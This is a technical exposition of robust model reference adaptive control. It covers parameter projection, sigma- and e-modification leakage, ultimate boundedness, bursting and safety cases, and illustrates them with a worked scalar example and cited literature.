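V' = −2e² + ed + k̃(Proj(k̂, xe) − xe).

The last term is never positive if k* lies in the inner set. This follows from the projection inequality, which for any number of parameters is

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Proj(θ̂, y) − y) ≤ 0.

When the projection is inactive, the left side is zero. Otherwise, it equals

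−f (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ∇f (∇fᵀy)/‖∇f‖².

Here f and ∇fᵀy are positive, because the projection is active only under those conditions. The proof needs convexity for the remaining factor. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ∇f ≥ f(θ̂) − f(θ*),

and the right side is positive because f(θ̂) > 0 and f(θ*) ≤ 0. In geometric terms, the motion that the operator removes always leads away from θ*. If the set had a dent, outward motion across it could lead towards θ*, and removing that motion could increase V.

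Without a disturbance, V' is still at most −2e², so the tracking error tends to zero as before. A dead zone gives up this accuracy. With a disturbance no larger than D, the projection also supplies a limit K on |k̃|, so V can be large only if e is large. It follows that

V' ≤ −2V + K²/γ + D²/4,

and e² eventually falls to about K²/γ + D²/4 or less. The controller does not need to know D. The bound is loose, however. If k̂ can range from −10 to 10 and k* = 3, then K = 13, and with γ = 1 the guarantee is only that the error ends up below about 13.

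### Three limits on a drifting gain

In the earlier drift example, r = 0, d = 0.5, γ = 1 and the gain starts at 3. The loop with two actuator lags becomes unstable once the gain passes 16.2.

With an outer limit of 10 and an inner limit of 9, the gain reaches 9 after about 11 minutes and then slowly approaches 10. The lagged loop is stable at that gain, and x settles near 0.5/9, or 0.056.

If the outer limit is 20 and the inner limit is 19, the projection is still inactive when the gain passes 16.2. The loop then starts to oscillate, and the oscillation grows without bound while the gain stays below 20.

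An outer limit of 0.8 is too low to stabilize the plant. Even without the lags, x grows at a rate of at least 0.2, so it doubles in about 3.5 seconds or less. The gain remains bounded, but k* = 3 lies outside the set, so the projection inequality does not apply to it.

A suitable upper limit must therefore be high enough to include the ideal gain and low enough to keep the lagged loop stable, and both requirements depend on the plant. If a could be as high as 3 instead of 1, the ideal gain would be 5 and the lagged loop would become unstable at a gain of 9.8, so even a limit of 10 would be unsafe. At a = 4, the ideal gain is 6 and the loop becomes unstable at 7.2. Above about a = 4.4, no limit meets both requirements.

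### Where the limits come from

Designers usually start from a range for the plant's physical parameters and use the matching condition to convert it to a range for the ideal gains. In the running example, a known bound ā on |a| means |k*| is at most ā + 2. The limit on the other side requires some knowledge of the neglected dynamics, such as a measurement of how far the actuator lags behind its commands.

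If the range is narrow, a fixed gain may stabilize every plant in it, in which case adaptation only improves the match to the model.

Tohidi, Yildiz and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Model Reference Adaptive Control Allocation for Constrained Systems*, derive limits on the adaptive parameters from the actuators' ranges. Their controller distributes a commanded force or moment among more actuators than the task requires, and each actuator may have lost an unknown part of its effectiveness. They first find which commands the actuators can carry out. They then limit the adaptive parameters so that none of these commands pushes an actuator beyond its range. Finally, they tighten the limits until the remaining mismatch is small enough for the outer control loop to handle.

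These limits may exclude the ideal parameters. If every actuator lost half its effectiveness, for example, the ideal parameters would double, and the actuators might not have the range to compensate. Tohidi and colleagues prove that the errors in their system remain bounded even in this case. The errors converge exponentially to a region that grows with the size of the command and with the possible distance between the estimates and the ideal parameters.

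This result does not cover the running example with a limit of 0.8. In the actuator problem, the regressor is the command, which the controller can keep within fixed bounds, but in the running example it is the state x = e + xm. When k* lies outside the limits, the projection can add as much as |k̃xe| to V', which includes the term |k̃|e². With a limit of 0.8, |k̃| is at least 2.2, so the added term can outweigh −2e². A limit of 2.5 also excludes k*, but the plant remains stable. With r = 1 and no disturbance, x then settles at 1.33 and the model at 1.

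### Gain matrices and separate limits

When parameters adapt at different speeds, the adaptation gain is a matrix Γ, and Γ Proj(θ̂, y) may point out of the set. Suppose that θ̂ lies on the outer boundary in the direction (1, 1), that y = (1, 0), and that Γ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The ordinary projection gives (0.5, −0.5), which is tangent to the ball, but multiplying by Γ turns it into (2, −0.5), which points outwards. The corrected operator, which Lavretsky and colleagues trace to Ioannou and Sun (1996), is

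Proj_Γ(θ̂, y) = Γy − f Γ∇f(∇fᵀΓy)/(∇fᵀΓ∇f)

when f > 0 and ∇fᵀΓy > 0, and Γy otherwise. In the example it gives (0.8, −0.8), which is tangent. The projection inequality becomes

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Γ⁻¹Proj_Γ(θ̂, y) − y) ≤ 0,

which fits the term θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃ in the Lyapunov function. Recent work still relies on this operator. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) uses it in every adaptive law and notes that its smoothness ensures unique solutions between updates of the stored data. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) extends the projection inequality to a gain matrix in the same way, as part of a method for keeping a plant's state inside a safe region.

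A ball around zero is often a poor description of what the designer knows. It treats positive and negative gains alike, even if only positive ones make sense. Tohidi and colleagues instead give each parameter its own lower and upper limits, θmin and θmax, with a margin ζ inside each, and use

f(θ) = (θ − θmin − ζ)(θ − θmax + ζ)/((θmax − θmin − ζ)ζ).

For limits of 1 and 10 and a margin of 1, this function is (k̂ − 2)(k̂ − 9)/8, so the projection does not alter the adaptation of gains between 2 and 9. If Γ is diagonal, each parameter can have its own one-dimensional projection and adaptation gain, so the matrix formula is unnecessary.

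Separate limits on the parameters also help indirect controllers that divide by b̂, an estimate of the input gain b, because a positive lower limit keeps b̂ away from zero. The designer still has to know the sign of b, because a convex set that contains both positive and negative values of b̂ also contains zero.

Separate limits on each parameter make the set a box, and at a corner several limits apply at once. Pomet and Praly round off the corners with a single smooth function whose inner set can be as close to the box as the designer likes. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) keeps the corners and uses the abrupt projection, which replaces y with the nearest direction that does not lead out of the set. The projection inequality still holds because the set is convex.

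### The projection algorithm in discrete time

In the literature on digital controllers, "projection algorithm" usually means a normalized gradient estimator. It does not limit the parameters. After each measurement, it moves the estimate to the nearest value that would have predicted that measurement exactly:

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + φ(t)ε(t+1)/‖φ(t)‖²,

where ε is the prediction error. The name refers to a projection onto the set of all parameter values that fit the latest measurement. With a single parameter and a regressor of 0.01, a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by 10.

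Shahab and Miller (2021) use both kinds of projection in *Model Reference Adaptive Control with Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior*. Their estimator performs the normalized update, then moves the result to the nearest point of a convex set. It skips the update if the error is larger than a wrong parameter within the known set could cause, since noise must then be responsible. They prove that the effect of the initial state decays exponentially and that the response to noise is at most proportional to the noise. The proof assumes a bounded set of possible plants, stable zeros, and a known delay and input sign.

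Many designers add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Shahab and Miller warn that this can destroy both exponential stability and the proportional noise bound. For plants that must hold a set point, *Adaptive Control with Set-Point Tracking and Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2025) proves a similar bound that holds even with the constant but has an extra term, which depends on the set point and the square root of the constant.

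### Robustness to unmodelled dynamics

*Robust continuous-time adaptive control by parameter projection* (Naik, Kumar and Ydstie, 1992) showed that adding only projection to a standard gradient law makes adaptive control robust to bounded disturbances and small unmodelled dynamics, for plants of any relative degree. According to the conference version (Naik, Kumar and Ydstie, 1991), all signals eventually enter a bounded region whose size does not depend on their initial values. How large the unmodelled dynamics could be remained an open question.

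In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues gave an explicit condition for linear plants with measured states. The error from unmodelled dynamics cannot be assumed to be bounded, but projection bounds the parameters before the tracking error is analysed. The loop then behaves like a linear system whose gains vary within known limits, and all signals stay bounded for any initial state of the plant. The condition is stricter for larger gain limits, so a designer who allows a wider range of gains can tolerate less unmodelled dynamics. The paper states its lemmas for any gain matrix and for an ideal parameter anywhere in the outer set, but they hold only for a single common adaptation gain and an ideal parameter in the inner set.

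In the setup Matsutani and colleagues use, the plant receives u plus the output of a stable filter driven by u. An actuator lag does not fit this form because it filters all of u before the plant receives it. They also apply the theorem to an approximation of a time delay, but concede that the condition then essentially requires a plant that is stable without control.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) covers actuator lags for plants with one state. In the notation of the running example, the designer must know a bound ā on |a|, and the inner limit must exceed ā + 2. The loop must also be stable for every a in the range when the gain is fixed at the outer limit.

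The proof is based on how the gain changes. If |x| becomes much larger than |xm|, xe is large and positive, and the gain comes close to its upper limit before the error can grow much further. Near that limit, the gain is nearly constant and the loop is stable, so the error shrinks. The gain can fall again only when xe is negative, which means x lies between zero and xm and the error is no larger than |xm|. The signals therefore remain bounded even though many gains inside the limits would leave the plant unstable. This holds for any bounded command, without persistent excitation, but the theorem does not include an external disturbance.

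The group tested the method on Rohrs and colleagues' example, whose loop becomes unstable when the feedback gain reaches a magnitude of 17.0. They set the limit at 16.7. With the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, which had destabilized the original controller, the gain entered the outer zone after 1,377 seconds and stayed there, and all signals remained bounded. Without the limit, the loop became unstable. With a constant command of 10, the gain oscillated permanently in and out of the outer zone.

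This is a partial answer to Rohrs and colleagues. The controller adapted only the feedback gain and used the correct value for the command gain. A gain of 16.7 also leaves a margin of only 2%, and an oscillation then takes about forty cycles to shrink by a factor of 2.7. The proof requires the gain to come within 4.57 × 10⁻⁸ of its limit. With an adaptation gain of 1, the paper's formula then gives a bound on the tracking error in the billions, although the error stayed below 1 in one of the simulations.

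Hussain (2017) extended the approach to linear plants with several measured states in a doctoral thesis at MIT. In the 2019 talk *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control*, Hussain gives the condition for the state to converge when the command is zero. A change of variables isolates one adaptive gain that behaves like the gain in the one-state proof. The proof treats the other gains as arbitrary time-varying gains within their projection limits and requires a transfer function that contains those limits to be strictly positive real. If this condition holds and the gains start within their limits, the state tends to zero from any starting point. To check the condition, the designer needs a model of the dynamics that the adaptive controller leaves out, or at least a description of their possible range.

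## Sigma-modification and e-modification

Projection stops drift only if the designer can specify a set that contains the ideal parameter. Leakage, which does not require such a set, adds a term to the adaptive law that pulls the parameters towards a fixed value, usually zero. A parameter can then stay away from that value only while the tracking error keeps driving it away.

### A constant pull towards zero

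Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, proposed the simplest version, which control theorists now call sigma-modification. In the notation used so far, the law becomes

θ̂' = −Γφ(eᵀPb) − σΓθ̂,

where σ is a small positive number. Ioannou and Kokotovic wrote the last term without Γ, so in their version a higher adaptation gain makes the leakage relatively weaker. For γ = 1 the two forms agree.

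With r = 0 and γ = 1, the law in the running example is k̂' = xe − σk̂. Take σ = 0.01 and the constant disturbance d = 0.5 that caused the drift. The gain comes to rest where the two terms cancel. Since x settles at d/(k̂ − 1), this happens when

k̂(k̂ − 1)² = d²/σ = 25,

so k̂ stops near 3.63 and x near 0.19. Without leakage, the gain would have passed 16.2 after 78 minutes and made the loop with two actuator lags unstable. With leakage, it would take a constant disturbance of about 6.1 to hold the gain that high. The sensor hum, which used to raise the gain by 0.005 per second without end, can now hold it no higher than 0.5 by itself.

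In the Lyapunov proof, leakage adds −σk̃k̂ to V'. Since k̂ = k̃ + k*,

V' ≤ −2e² + ed − σk̃²/2 + σk*²/2.

Unlike any term in the original V', the third term grows more negative as the parameter error grows. V therefore falls whenever either error is large enough. The designer does not need to know a bound on d or k* to use the law, although both affect the size of the region where the errors end up.

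That argument leaves out unmodelled dynamics. Ioannou and Kokotovic included them and proved a weaker result. If the unmodelled dynamics are fast enough and the command is limited in size and rate, every motion that starts within a certain region stays bounded and enters a smaller region. Their simulated plant has a = 4, an ideal gain of 7 and an adaptation gain of 5. Its unmodelled dynamics have a time constant μ and act much like a short delay.

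| μ | Command | Initial error | σ | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 sin 2t | 1 | 0.06 | Bounded |
| 0.05 | 3 sin 10t | 1 | 0, 0.02 or 0.06 | Unbounded |
| 0.05 | 3 sin 10t | 1 | 0.08 | Bounded |
| 0.05 | 15 sin 2t | 1 | 0 or 0.06 | Unbounded |
| 0.05 | 3 sin 2t | 2.5 | Any | Unbounded |
| 0.08 | 3 sin 2t | 1 | Any | Unbounded |

Leakage prevented instability in one case and failed to do so in three. With a fixed gain, this plant is stable only if the gain is between 4 and 1/μ − 4. The upper limit is 16 for μ = 0.05 but only 8.5 for μ = 0.08, so even the ideal gain has little margin in the last row.

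### The cost when nothing is wrong

Without the disturbance, x cannot stay at zero. If it did, leakage alone would act on the gain and pull it towards zero, and below 1 the gain no longer stabilizes the plant. The loop can come to rest only where k̂ = 1 and x² = σ, so x = ±0.1. Ioannou and Kokotovic likewise state that, without unmodelled dynamics, leakage causes an error of order √σ. They accept this error in exchange for boundedness, and say that the size of σ "reflects our ignorance" of the neglected dynamics.

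The approach to ±0.1 is slow. Near the resting point, the loop oscillates with a period of about 44 seconds, and the oscillation takes about 200 seconds to shrink by a factor of 2.7. The earlier part of the run is worse. From x = 1 and k̂ = 0, the gain first climbs to about 2.4 and x decays to nearly zero, as it did without leakage. The gain then decays and drops below 1 after about 88 seconds. x starts to grow again, but from a value so close to zero that it stays small for another two minutes. Near t = 210, x bursts to 0.7, which drives the gain back up, and smaller bursts follow. On a real plant, noise would start the burst sooner, before the gain had fallen so far, and the burst would be smaller.

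Stepanyan and Krishnakumar, in *Input and Output Performance of M-MRAC in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances*, show such bursts in a two-state unstable plant with σ = 0.03. Raising the adaptation gain from 1 to 100 made the bursts smaller but did not remove them. Designers who want a small final error choose a small σ, but Stepanyan and Krishnakumar expect this to cause bursting if the command is not rich enough. They avoid bursting by feeding the tracking error back into the reference model, which moves the model towards the plant.

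The offset also depends on the unknown plant. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, study almost the same plant with a fixed feedback gain c and a cubic damping term added to the adaptive controller. If a exceeds c, the state settles away from zero, at a distance that grows with a − c. Their simulation uses a = 3, c = 1, σ = 0.5 and an adaptation gain of 10, and it starts at only 0.5 with no disturbance. For these values, their formula puts the resting point at 0.31. They credit sigma-modification with simplicity and with exponential convergence at a rate the designer can choose, but they object that nobody can calculate the remaining offset without knowing the plant parameter that the controller is meant to handle.

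Excitation reduces this bias. With σ = 0.01 and r = 1, the running example settles at x = 1.03 and k̂ = 2.94, close to the model's value of 1 and the ideal gain of 3. With r = 0.1, it settles at x = 0.2, twice the model's value of 0.1, and k̂ = 2.

### Scaling the pull by the error

Narendra and Annaswamy (1987), in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*, made the leakage proportional to the size of the tracking error. With a coefficient of 0.1, e-modification turns the law in the example into

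k̂' = xe − 0.1|e|k̂.

When the error is zero, the gain now stays constant. From x = 1 and k̂ = 0 with no disturbance, x goes to zero and k̂ stops near 2.2, slightly below the 2.41 reached under the original law. With d = 0.5, the loop settles at x = 0.28 and k̂ = 2.79. The error is larger than under sigma-modification because the leakage coefficient, 0.1 × 0.28, is nearly three times σ = 0.01.

The leakage term vanishes with the error, as Patil says of the confinement, but the error itself need not vanish. The example has further resting points at x = ±0.1 and k̂ = 1, where x² and 0.1|x|k̂ are equal, and a loop that starts close to one of them spirals into it. The outcome again depends on the command. With r = 1, the ideal gain of 3 is a stable resting point and tracking is exact. With r = 0.1 and a start from rest with k̂ = 0, e-modification ends at x = 0.2 and k̂ = 2, as sigma-modification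 did. According to the abstract of the 1987 paper, in the ideal case without disturbances, solutions are bounded and the origin of the error equations, where every error is zero, is exponentially stable. In the conference version of *A New Adaptive Law for Robust Adaptation without Persistent Excitation*, Narendra and Annaswamy (1986) make the corresponding stability claim only for a command that is sufficiently persistently exciting, so "without persistent excitation" in the title refers to robustness.

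### A better target, or a pull only outside a set

Pulling a gain towards zero is often a poor choice, since a zero gain leaves an unstable plant uncontrolled. If the designer has a prior guess k0, the leakage term can be −σ(k̂ − k0) instead. In the example with r = 0 and no disturbance, k0 = 2 removes the offset, because the gain can rest at 2, where the plant is stable. If a were 4 instead of 1, this guess would be too low to stabilize the plant, and x would settle at ±√(σ(a − k0)), or about ±0.14.

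When a controller adds an adaptive correction to a fixed baseline gain, leakage that pulls the correction towards zero pulls the total gain towards the baseline. This is another reason to follow Landau and colleagues' advice to design a robust controller first and then add adaptation.

Switching sigma-modification adds leakage to the adaptive law only when the estimate is outside a chosen set. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, give a version for online regression that uses a known bounded convex set containing the ideal parameter. Their proof that all signals stay bounded assumes bounded features. In a feedback loop the features include the plant's state, so one would first have to prove that the state is bounded.

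In the running example, suppose the leakage acts only when |k̂| exceeds 5, and k* lies between −5 and 5. Whenever the leakage is on, k̃ has the same sign as k̂, so the term −σk̃k̂ that it adds to the Lyapunov derivative is negative. Without a disturbance, the tracking error therefore tends to zero, as it did under the original law.

An abrupt switch would turn on and off repeatedly at the edge of the set, so designers often increase the leakage gradually. If it rises from zero at a gain of 5 to its full strength of 0.01 at a gain of 10, the gain with d = 0.5 settles at about 5.9. A large disturbance can still push the gain past 10. For example, a constant disturbance of 6.1 would hold it at 16.2, whereas projection with an outer limit of 10 would keep it below 10 under any disturbance.

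### Information, penalty and limit

Gaudio and colleagues identify sigma-modification with L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to a model's loss to discourage the model from fitting noise. The gradient of the penalty (σ/2)‖θ̂‖² is σθ̂, so gradient descent on it with the gain Γ gives exactly the leakage term −σΓθ̂. The rest of the adaptive law is the gradient of a squared error in regression problems, but in a feedback loop it comes from the Lyapunov proof.

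Patil uses the same correspondence to separate three ways of confining an estimate. Data confine it because wrong values fit the measurements badly. A penalty counts against some values more than others, regardless of the measurements. A hard limit, such as projection, excludes some values and has no effect on the rest. Only the data provide information about the plant. Where many values fit the data equally well, the penalty alone determines which of them becomes the estimate.

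Zhao's plant x' = x + 3u, with the controller u = k̂_x x + k̂_r r, shows how that choice can mislead. Under a constant command, any two gains that add up to −1/3 fit the data, and the smallest such pair is −1/6 and −1/6. With these gains the closed loop is x' = 0.5x − 0.5r, which has the correct equilibrium but is unstable. If the gains start at their ideal values of −5/3 and 4/3, leakage with σ = 0.01 moves them along the line of equally good pairs, and the closed loop becomes unstable after about 220 seconds. Until then the tracking error stays below 1% of the command. The burst that follows supplies the information that the constant command did not.

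Projection would not move the gains along this line, but it would not stop noise from moving them either. In Patil's stochastic version of adaptation, a noisy estimate likewise wanders in directions without data until it reaches a limit, whereas a penalty keeps it from wandering far.

A designer can still build knowledge of the aircraft into a penalty or a limit, such as a guess from wind-tunnel tests or a range that physics imposes. But this knowledge predates the run, and if it is wrong, neither the penalty nor the limit can reveal the error.

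### Choosing between leakage and projection

The laws compare as follows for the running example with r = 0, γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and k̂(0) = 0.

| Law | Knowledge of k* required | Without a disturbance | With d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-modification, σ = 0.01 | None | x tends to 0.1 after bursts | k̂ = 3.63, x = 0.19 |
| The same, pulling towards 2 | A stabilizing guess | x tends to 0 | k̂ = 4.30, x = 0.15 |
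| e-modification, coefficient 0.1 | None | x tends to 0 from this start | k̂ = 2.79, x = 0.28 |
| Switching leakage beyond 5 | Its size is at most 5 | x tends to 0 | k̂ = 5.9, x = 0.10 |
| Projection, limits of 9 and 10 | Its size is at most 9 | x tends to 0 | k̂ nears 10, x nears 0.056 |

The smaller errors in the lower rows come from higher gains, which leave less margin before the actuator lags make the loop unstable.

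Projection is better when the designer can justify a range for the ideal parameters and every gain in that range is safe. It has no drawback when the range is right, and its limit holds whatever the plant does. Gibson and colleagues formally assume a known bound on the ideal parameter, which can be hard to obtain in practice. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* reports that the 2017 rocket experiments confirmed that projection prevents drift, but found no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. It suggests running several experiments without projection and observing how far the parameters move. Relying on these runs alone to set the limit is risky, because slow drift barely shows in a short run and the recorded gains may already have drifted.

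If the designer cannot justify a range for the parameter, leakage towards a gain known to stabilize the plant is safer than leakage towards zero. Some designers combine the methods. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, for example, uses stored data, sigma-modification and projection in one adaptive law. Its error bound includes a term proportional to the leakage strength. The paper also notes that without excitation, no adaptive law can narrow down the parameter further than the projection set does.

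El Rifai and Youcef-Toumi, in *Robust Adaptive Control of a Class of Switched Systems*, apply a generalized form of leakage to plants that switch between modes, without needing prior bounds on the parameters or disturbances. But if the controller keeps separate gains for each mode, leakage erodes the ones not in use. Tao, Roy and Baldi (2020), in *The Issue of Transients in Leakage-based Model Reference Adaptive Control*, point out that the controller must then relearn them at every switch. With σ = 0.01, for example, an unused gain of 3 falls below 1 in 110 seconds, and when its mode returns, the plant is unstable until the gain recovers.

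## What ultimate boundedness does and does not promise

Under a persistent disturbance, leakage and projection keep the errors bounded but do not bring them to zero. The usual theorem for such designs establishes uniform ultimate boundedness, which is easy to mistake for a stronger guarantee.

### The definition

The errors are uniformly ultimately bounded if they eventually stay within a fixed radius b, however large they are at the start. For every starting radius R, there must be a duration T, independent of the start time, such that all errors that start within R stay within b once T has passed.

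Because b is chosen before R, the same final ball applies to all initial errors. T is chosen after R, so larger initial errors may take longer to shrink. "Uniformly" means that T does not depend on the starting time. "Ultimately" means that the bound b applies only after time T, and "bounded" allows the errors to keep moving inside the ball forever. If the result holds only for R up to some limit, the guarantee is local.

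| Property | Meaning | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Each start has its own limit | x' = 0 |
| Uniform ultimate boundedness | All starts end in the same ball | x' = −x + 0.5 sin t |
| Asymptotic stability | Small errors stay small and tend to zero | x' = −x³ |
| Exponential stability | Errors also shrink at least as fast as a decaying exponential | x' = −x |

Under the original adaptive law with r = 0 and d = 0, the gain in the running example is bounded but not ultimately bounded. If x starts at zero, a gain that starts at 100 stays there. With leakage, trajectories from all initial conditions eventually enter the same ball.

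### Calculating the bound

Most proofs arrive at an inequality of the form

V' ≤ −αV + β,

with positive constants α and β. Whenever V exceeds β/α, the right side is negative and V falls. Solving the inequality gives

V(t) ≤ β/α + (V(0) − β/α) exp(−αt),

so V drops below any level above β/α in a finite time.

Take the running example with sigma-modification, σ = 0.01, γ = 1 and d = 0.5. The Lyapunov derivative satisfies

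V' ≤ −2e² + ed − 0.005k̃² + 0.045,

where the last number is σk*²/2. Completing the square gives ed ≤ e² + d²/4, and d²/4 is 0.0625. Since V = e²/2 + k̃²/2, it follows that

V' ≤ −0.01V + 0.1075.

The ultimate bound on V is therefore 10.75, and the ultimate bound on |e| is √21.5, or about 4.6. The bound on V decays with a time constant of 1/α = 100 seconds, so if V starts at 100, the bound takes almost ten minutes to fall below 11.

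With r = 0, the error settles near 0.19, about one twenty-fourth of the bound. A loop whose error swung between −4 and 4 forever would also satisfy the theorem. The bound also allows gains from −1.6 to 7.6, and the plant is unstable at any fixed gain below 1. The theorem therefore rules out errors that grow without limit, but it guarantees almost nothing about how closely the plant follows the model.

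The bound is also a poor guide to tuning. For γ = 1, its square is k*² + d²/(2σ), which is 9 + 12.5 here. Raising σ to 0.1 lowers the bound to 3.2, but the actual error rises to 0.46 because stronger leakage holds the gain further down. Raising γ to 100 with σ unchanged cuts the bound to 0.46, but this calculation leaves out actuator lags and noise. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reports that high adaptation gains often cause rapid oscillation in the tracking error.

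### What the bound leaves open

The bound of 4.6 uses k* = 3 and d = 0.5, neither of which the designer knows. The theorem still holds without these values, but the designer can't calculate the bound. If the designer can show only that |a| is at most 4, k* could be 6 and the bound becomes 7.0. Gibson and colleagues derive an explicit bound for a projection-based controller with a disturbance and changing parameters. It grows with the width of the parameter set, the speed at which the ideal parameters change and the size of the disturbance, so a designer needs a justified value for each to calculate it.

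The definition also sets no limit on the errors before T. Suppose r = 0, d = 0, x starts at 0.1 and the gain starts at −5, perhaps because the controller adapted to that value before a fault. Under the original law, x and k̂ move along a circle, and x rises to 6 in 0.8 seconds and then decays. Leakage with σ = 0.01 hardly changes this trajectory in so short a time.

A bound on the length of an error vector also may not limit the quantities that could break the aircraft. If the vector combines bank angle in radians with roll rate in radians per second, a ball of radius 1 allows a bank error of 57 degrees. In the running example with r = 0, the ultimate ball allows a control input of about 21, although the loop settles with an input of only 0.69.

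Such demands matter because actuators have limits. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarize adaptive designs that account for a limited input. These designs keep all signals bounded from any initial state if the plant is stable without control, but only from initial states within a certain region if it is unstable. The plant x' = x + u + d shows why. If |u| cannot exceed 5 and d = 0.5, x grows from any value above 4.5, whatever the controller does. The ball of radius 4.6 therefore includes states from which this plant cannot recover.

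### Bursting

Anderson analysed bursting, the brief loss of good tracking after a long quiet period, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985).

Annaswamy and Fradkov explain it with a discrete-time plant whose controller has two adjustable gains. At a constant set point of 1, the closed loop is

y(t+1) = g y(t) + h,

where g and h depend on the gains. The output rests at 1 whenever g + h = 1, so g can drift between −1 and 1 without a lasting error. Small disturbances supply the drift. Once g passes −1, every deviation from the set point changes sign and grows at the next step. The resulting oscillation excites the plant, so the adaptive law quickly corrects the gains. The loop settles at another point where g + h = 1, and the drift can begin again.

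Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, produces bursts without any noise. The plant is

y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) + c + u(t),

but the designer's model omits the constant c. The controller is u = 1 − θ̂y, and a normalized gradient estimator adjusts θ̂. The output can rest exactly at its target of 1, but only with θ̂ = 1.5 + c, because the estimator attributes the effect of c to the parameter. With Åström's adaptation settings, this resting point is stable for c = 0.9 and becomes unstable above about 0.95. Beyond that threshold, θ̂ creeps upwards until the output starts to swing. During large swings c matters less, so the estimator moves θ̂ back towards 1.5, where the loop is stable. The output calms down and θ̂ starts to climb again.

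The whole cycle can take place inside the ultimate bound. With no disturbance, sigma-modification caused x to burst to 0.7 after more than three minutes near zero, but this is still below the bound of 3 that the formula above gives for that case.

Smaller disturbances do not necessarily mean smaller bursts. Tsakalis (1997) proves this for a broad class of estimators in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*. Suppose an estimator must find k* = 3 from measurements y = k*w + d and confines its estimate to the range from −10 to 10. If w is 0.001 and d is −0.013, then y equals −10w, so the estimate converges to −10, which fits the data perfectly. When w later jumps to 1, the prediction is wrong by about 13. A disturbance a hundred times smaller can cause the same error if the initial w is also a hundred times smaller. The worst-case error therefore depends on the width of the parameter set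 and the size of the regressor, however small the disturbance is.

In this construction, the disturbance and the regressor are chosen together to mislead the estimator, and a real feedback loop may never produce such a sequence. The construction shows that a better guarantee needs further assumptions, but not that bursts are common. Tsakalis also points out that root-mean-square error, a common measure of performance, can stay small because bursts are short. Dead zones help if the true parameters are constant. If the parameters vary, their changes can go unnoticed while the regressor is near zero, and the error appears when the regressor grows again.

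Parameter drift after a quiet period remains a practical concern. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) describes it in controllers that damp vibrating structures, where successful damping removes the excitation. The paper proposes using measured performance to decide when to stop adapting, without changing the adaptive law.

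### Designs for tighter transients

A closed-loop reference model feeds the tracking error back into the model. In the running example it becomes

xm' = −2xm + 2r + ℓ(x − xm),

where ℓ is a positive gain. Without a disturbance, the error equation is e' = −(2 + ℓ)e − k̃x, and the original adaptive law gives V' = −(2 + ℓ)e². Starting from V = 4.5, the integral of e² is at most 2.25 for ℓ = 0 and 0.375 for ℓ = 10.

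Part of this improvement comes from moving the model towards the plant. The operator still wants the plant to follow the original model, which can now differ from the modified one. The same argument limits this difference only to about 3.1 for ℓ = 10 and about 10.5 for ℓ = 100. Gibson and colleagues call this trade-off the water-bed effect. They measure the transient by how fast the input changes, since rapid changes can excite unmodelled dynamics and exceed actuator rate limits. In simulation, their controller had a smoother input than the classical one when ℓ and the adaptation gain were well chosen, but a poor choice made the input less smooth.

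The paper concludes that the optimized design is clearly better, but its theoretical comparison is between upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove a smaller actual transient. The analysis also assumes both a known limit on the ideal parameters and a limit on how fast the command changes.

Barrier Lyapunov functions instead place a hard limit L on the error. Replace e²/2 in V with

½ log(L²/(L² − e²)),

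which becomes infinite as |e| approaches L. The adaptive law k̂' = γxe/(L² − e²) then cancels the unknown term and leaves V' = −2e²/(L² − e²) when there is no disturbance. V cannot increase, so |e| never reaches L. With a constant disturbance smaller than 2L, the error still stays within the limit, but the gain can drift as before.

The designer can choose L without knowing k*, but the error must start inside the limit, and the actuator must deliver whatever input the controller commands, without lag. The adaptive law divides by L² − e², so it becomes undefined if sensor noise pushes the measured error to L.

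Prescribed-performance designs let the error limit shrink over time, for example from 2 to 0.1 along a decaying exponential. The designer can therefore specify both the speed of the response and its final accuracy. Funnel control is one version, which requires certain assumptions about the plant and an initial error inside the boundary. If the input is limited, the designer must also show that the actuator is strong enough to always keep the error inside.

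### The theorem in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Jacklin cites its use in Europe's nuclear industry and Australia's offshore oil industry. Rushby (2009) argues in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that certification by fixed standards works well in conservative fields but is likely to be less effective where innovation outpaces experience.

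Ultimate boundedness supports the conditional claim that, if the premises hold, the errors enter a stated ball within a stated time and remain there. The proof is evidence only for that conditional, so the running example would also need, at least, separate evidence that the premises hold.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The uncertainty is matched and linear in constant parameters | Physical analysis and tests across operating conditions |
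| k* and d lie within stated limits | Measurements of the plant and its environment |
| Lags, sampling and actuator limits do not invalidate the proof | Hardware tests and analysis of the digital implementation |
| The loop starts in the permitted region | Checks before adaptation begins |
| Every state in the ball is safe | Analysis of loads, clearances and recovery |

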